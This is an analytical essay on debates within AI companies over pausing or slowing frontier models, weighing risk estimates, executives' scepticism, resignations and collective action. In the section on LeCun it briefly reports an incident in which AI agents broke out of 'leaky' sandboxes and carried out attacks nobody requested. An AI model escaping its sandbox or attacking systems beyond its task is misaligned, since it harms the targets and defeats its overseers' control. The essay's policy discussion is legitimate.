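Staff disagreed about how far companies should restrict their models. Some thought researchers could solve the models' safety problems, which would justify holding the models back until they had. Others doubted this and wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. A third proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell products based on them for business, science or mathematics. This would preserve some of the revenue, but the models would still pose a danger inside the companies.

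The sources also feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees thought executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the hardest safety work was still ahead and the company might hold back "even when it costs us", citing its pretraining delay.

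Neither reply disputed the danger. The delay is better evidence than a statement that a company "may" slow down, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic would abandon a finished model that it couldn't make safe.

A day after the report, Amodei said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, partly to limit AI's ability to develop stronger systems on its own. But he also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" on human control (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Leaders who distrust each other this much will struggle to agree on a joint slowdown without outside verification.

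### Executives who think the danger is exaggerated

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs, rejects the premise that the others share. He says he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blames the Hugging Face incident on people. The agents were meant to stay in sandboxes, closed environments for testing software, but he says the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks such incidents are completely preventable and that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity.

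LeCun has also argued for years that language models alone won't lead to human-level intelligence, and that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. He expects engineers to make AI safe the way they made jet engines reliable, by building it and improving the design. He thinks effective altruism, a philosophical movement with many followers in AI safety, has made people at the companies paranoid and led them to make bad decisions. In his view, Amodei and Altman are frightening the public and harming their own industry.

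His account of the Hugging Face incident is partly convincing, since better sandboxes might well have stopped the agents. He also said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do, but nobody had asked for the attacks. If AI companies understand security as poorly as he thinks, they have a reason to delay dangerous work until they fix the sandboxes. His argument is stronger against a pause of many years than against one of a few months.

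Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further in September 2026, saying there was a "0% chance" that AI would end the world by 2030 (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*). He considers such predictions irresponsible and unscientific, and prefers existing laws to new rules for AI. He told an audience that the predictions "are hurtful" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*) and called the fears a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*). He also suspects that AI leaders who issue warnings have "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

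Huang is right that Coxon's date is frightening and that nobody can derive it from an established theory. But his claim about 2030 conflicts less with the insiders' estimates than it seems to. Hubinger's minimum estimate of 10% within a decade implies only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030, if the risk is spread evenly. So Hubinger could expect the world to survive until then, and its survival would not show that he had exaggerated the risk. A chance of exactly zero is much harder to defend. Huang also has a financial interest in the question, because his company sells chips that a long slowdown might leave unsold.

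Marcus also thinks extinction is unrealistic, but he takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously. His case for restraint would rest on harms that are already visible. Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, thinks that markets, cooperation within the industry and contact with government can reduce the dangers. He was in a dispute with Anthropic over its safeguards at the time.

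Some staff at frontier companies take superintelligence seriously but still oppose a pause. They argue that it would deprive people of AI's benefits, and that computing power would accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterward. In Gan's model, by contrast, that extra computing power is a slight advantage.

Some of these employees also think the chance of catastrophe is tiny because people would respond as the danger became obvious. That is a reasonable forecast, but it isn't an argument against a slowdown if slowing down is one of the responses it assumes.

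### Who speaks and who stays silent

The public record overrepresents people with complaints, because an employee who thinks the company is handling the risks well has little reason to resign or call a journalist. Others may be more worried than they sound, since large companies often control which employees give interviews, and researchers who want to keep their influence may choose milder words.

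Mills had more than two dozen sources, including some outside OpenAI and Anthropic. That is a large number for a news report, but the two companies employ thousands of people. Because the sources were anonymous, readers can't tell how many had worked with the models in question, or how many wanted to stop training altogether.

The July signatories gave their names, but they are a small fraction of the staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Dividing the signatures by total staff would be misleading, because most employees of Google and Meta don't work on frontier models. Employees who didn't sign also didn't necessarily disagree.

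Accounts of what leaders privately believe conflict. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Several of Mills's sources thought executives were out of touch with the risks. Coxon said that some leaders are more afraid in private than in public, though Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* notes that nobody can independently verify this. All three could be right if executives worry a lot about superintelligence but less than their staff about the model they are about to release.

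### Whose company should stop

The table sorts the main disputes by the premise that best explains each. Several involve more than one premise, and Sharma's letter is too vague to place with much confidence.

| Premise | Dispute | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (p) | Extinction warnings, 2026 | LeCun and Huang: extinction isn't a realistic worry | Hubinger: more than 10% within a decade |
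| Cost of holding back (C) | Advertising in ChatGPT, 2026 | Hitzig: the revenue will tempt OpenAI to exploit users | OpenAI: advertising pays for free access |
| What time buys (f) | Superalignment, 2024 | Leike: safety research needs far more resources in advance | Altman and Brockman: experience with real systems will guide the work |
| What time buys (f) | Unreleased models, 2026 | Some staff: researchers can fix the problems | Others: companies should stop training new models |
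| What rivals do (r) | Coxon's resignation, 2026 | Coxon: racing will make even a careful company cut corners | Anthropic, as Coxon describes it: no rival would act as responsibly |
| What rivals do (r) | July statement, 2026 | Gao: companies must coordinate to slow down | The shared request: develop the tools to slow down later |
| Trust in leaders | Founding of Anthropic, 2020–21 | The founders: pursue their own vision with people they trust | OpenAI: continue under its existing leaders |
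| Trust in leaders | Sharma's resignation, 2026 | Sharma: pressure makes it hard to act on shared values | Anthropic: its safeguards are among the industry's strongest |

Only the first row is about whether the danger is real, and none of the named sceptics works at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A company's chief executive may be as worried as the people who resign. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. That could include outcomes less severe than extinction, so his figure isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's.

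Different estimates of the chance of catastrophe would rarely change the decision. If the chance is 10%, a $10 billion delay must remove 1 part in 80,000 of the risk to be worthwhile. If the chance is 25%, it must remove 1 part in 200,000. A disagreement about how much of the risk the delay removes can matter far more, because someone who thinks a careless rival would take over will expect the same delay to increase the risk.

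Most people who accept the danger have kept working on AI, though often for a different company. Amodei left OpenAI and built a competitor, which Leike later joined, and Sutskever started another. Coxon is unusual because he said he was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He urged other researchers not to use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to put their heads down, which would apply the replaceability argument to their own jobs.

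A company can easily replace one employee who resigns, but not hundreds who leave at once. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave over the firing of their chief executive, and the company reinstated him within days. The July signatories made no such threat, and they addressed their request to the US government instead of their employers. If the researchers who train models at several rival companies threatened to stop work together, their leaders could no longer answer that a competitor would carry on, at least until a company outside the group caught up. But OpenAI's staff had an offer of jobs at Microsoft when they made their threat, and researchers who demanded a slowdown might have no other jobs to go to.
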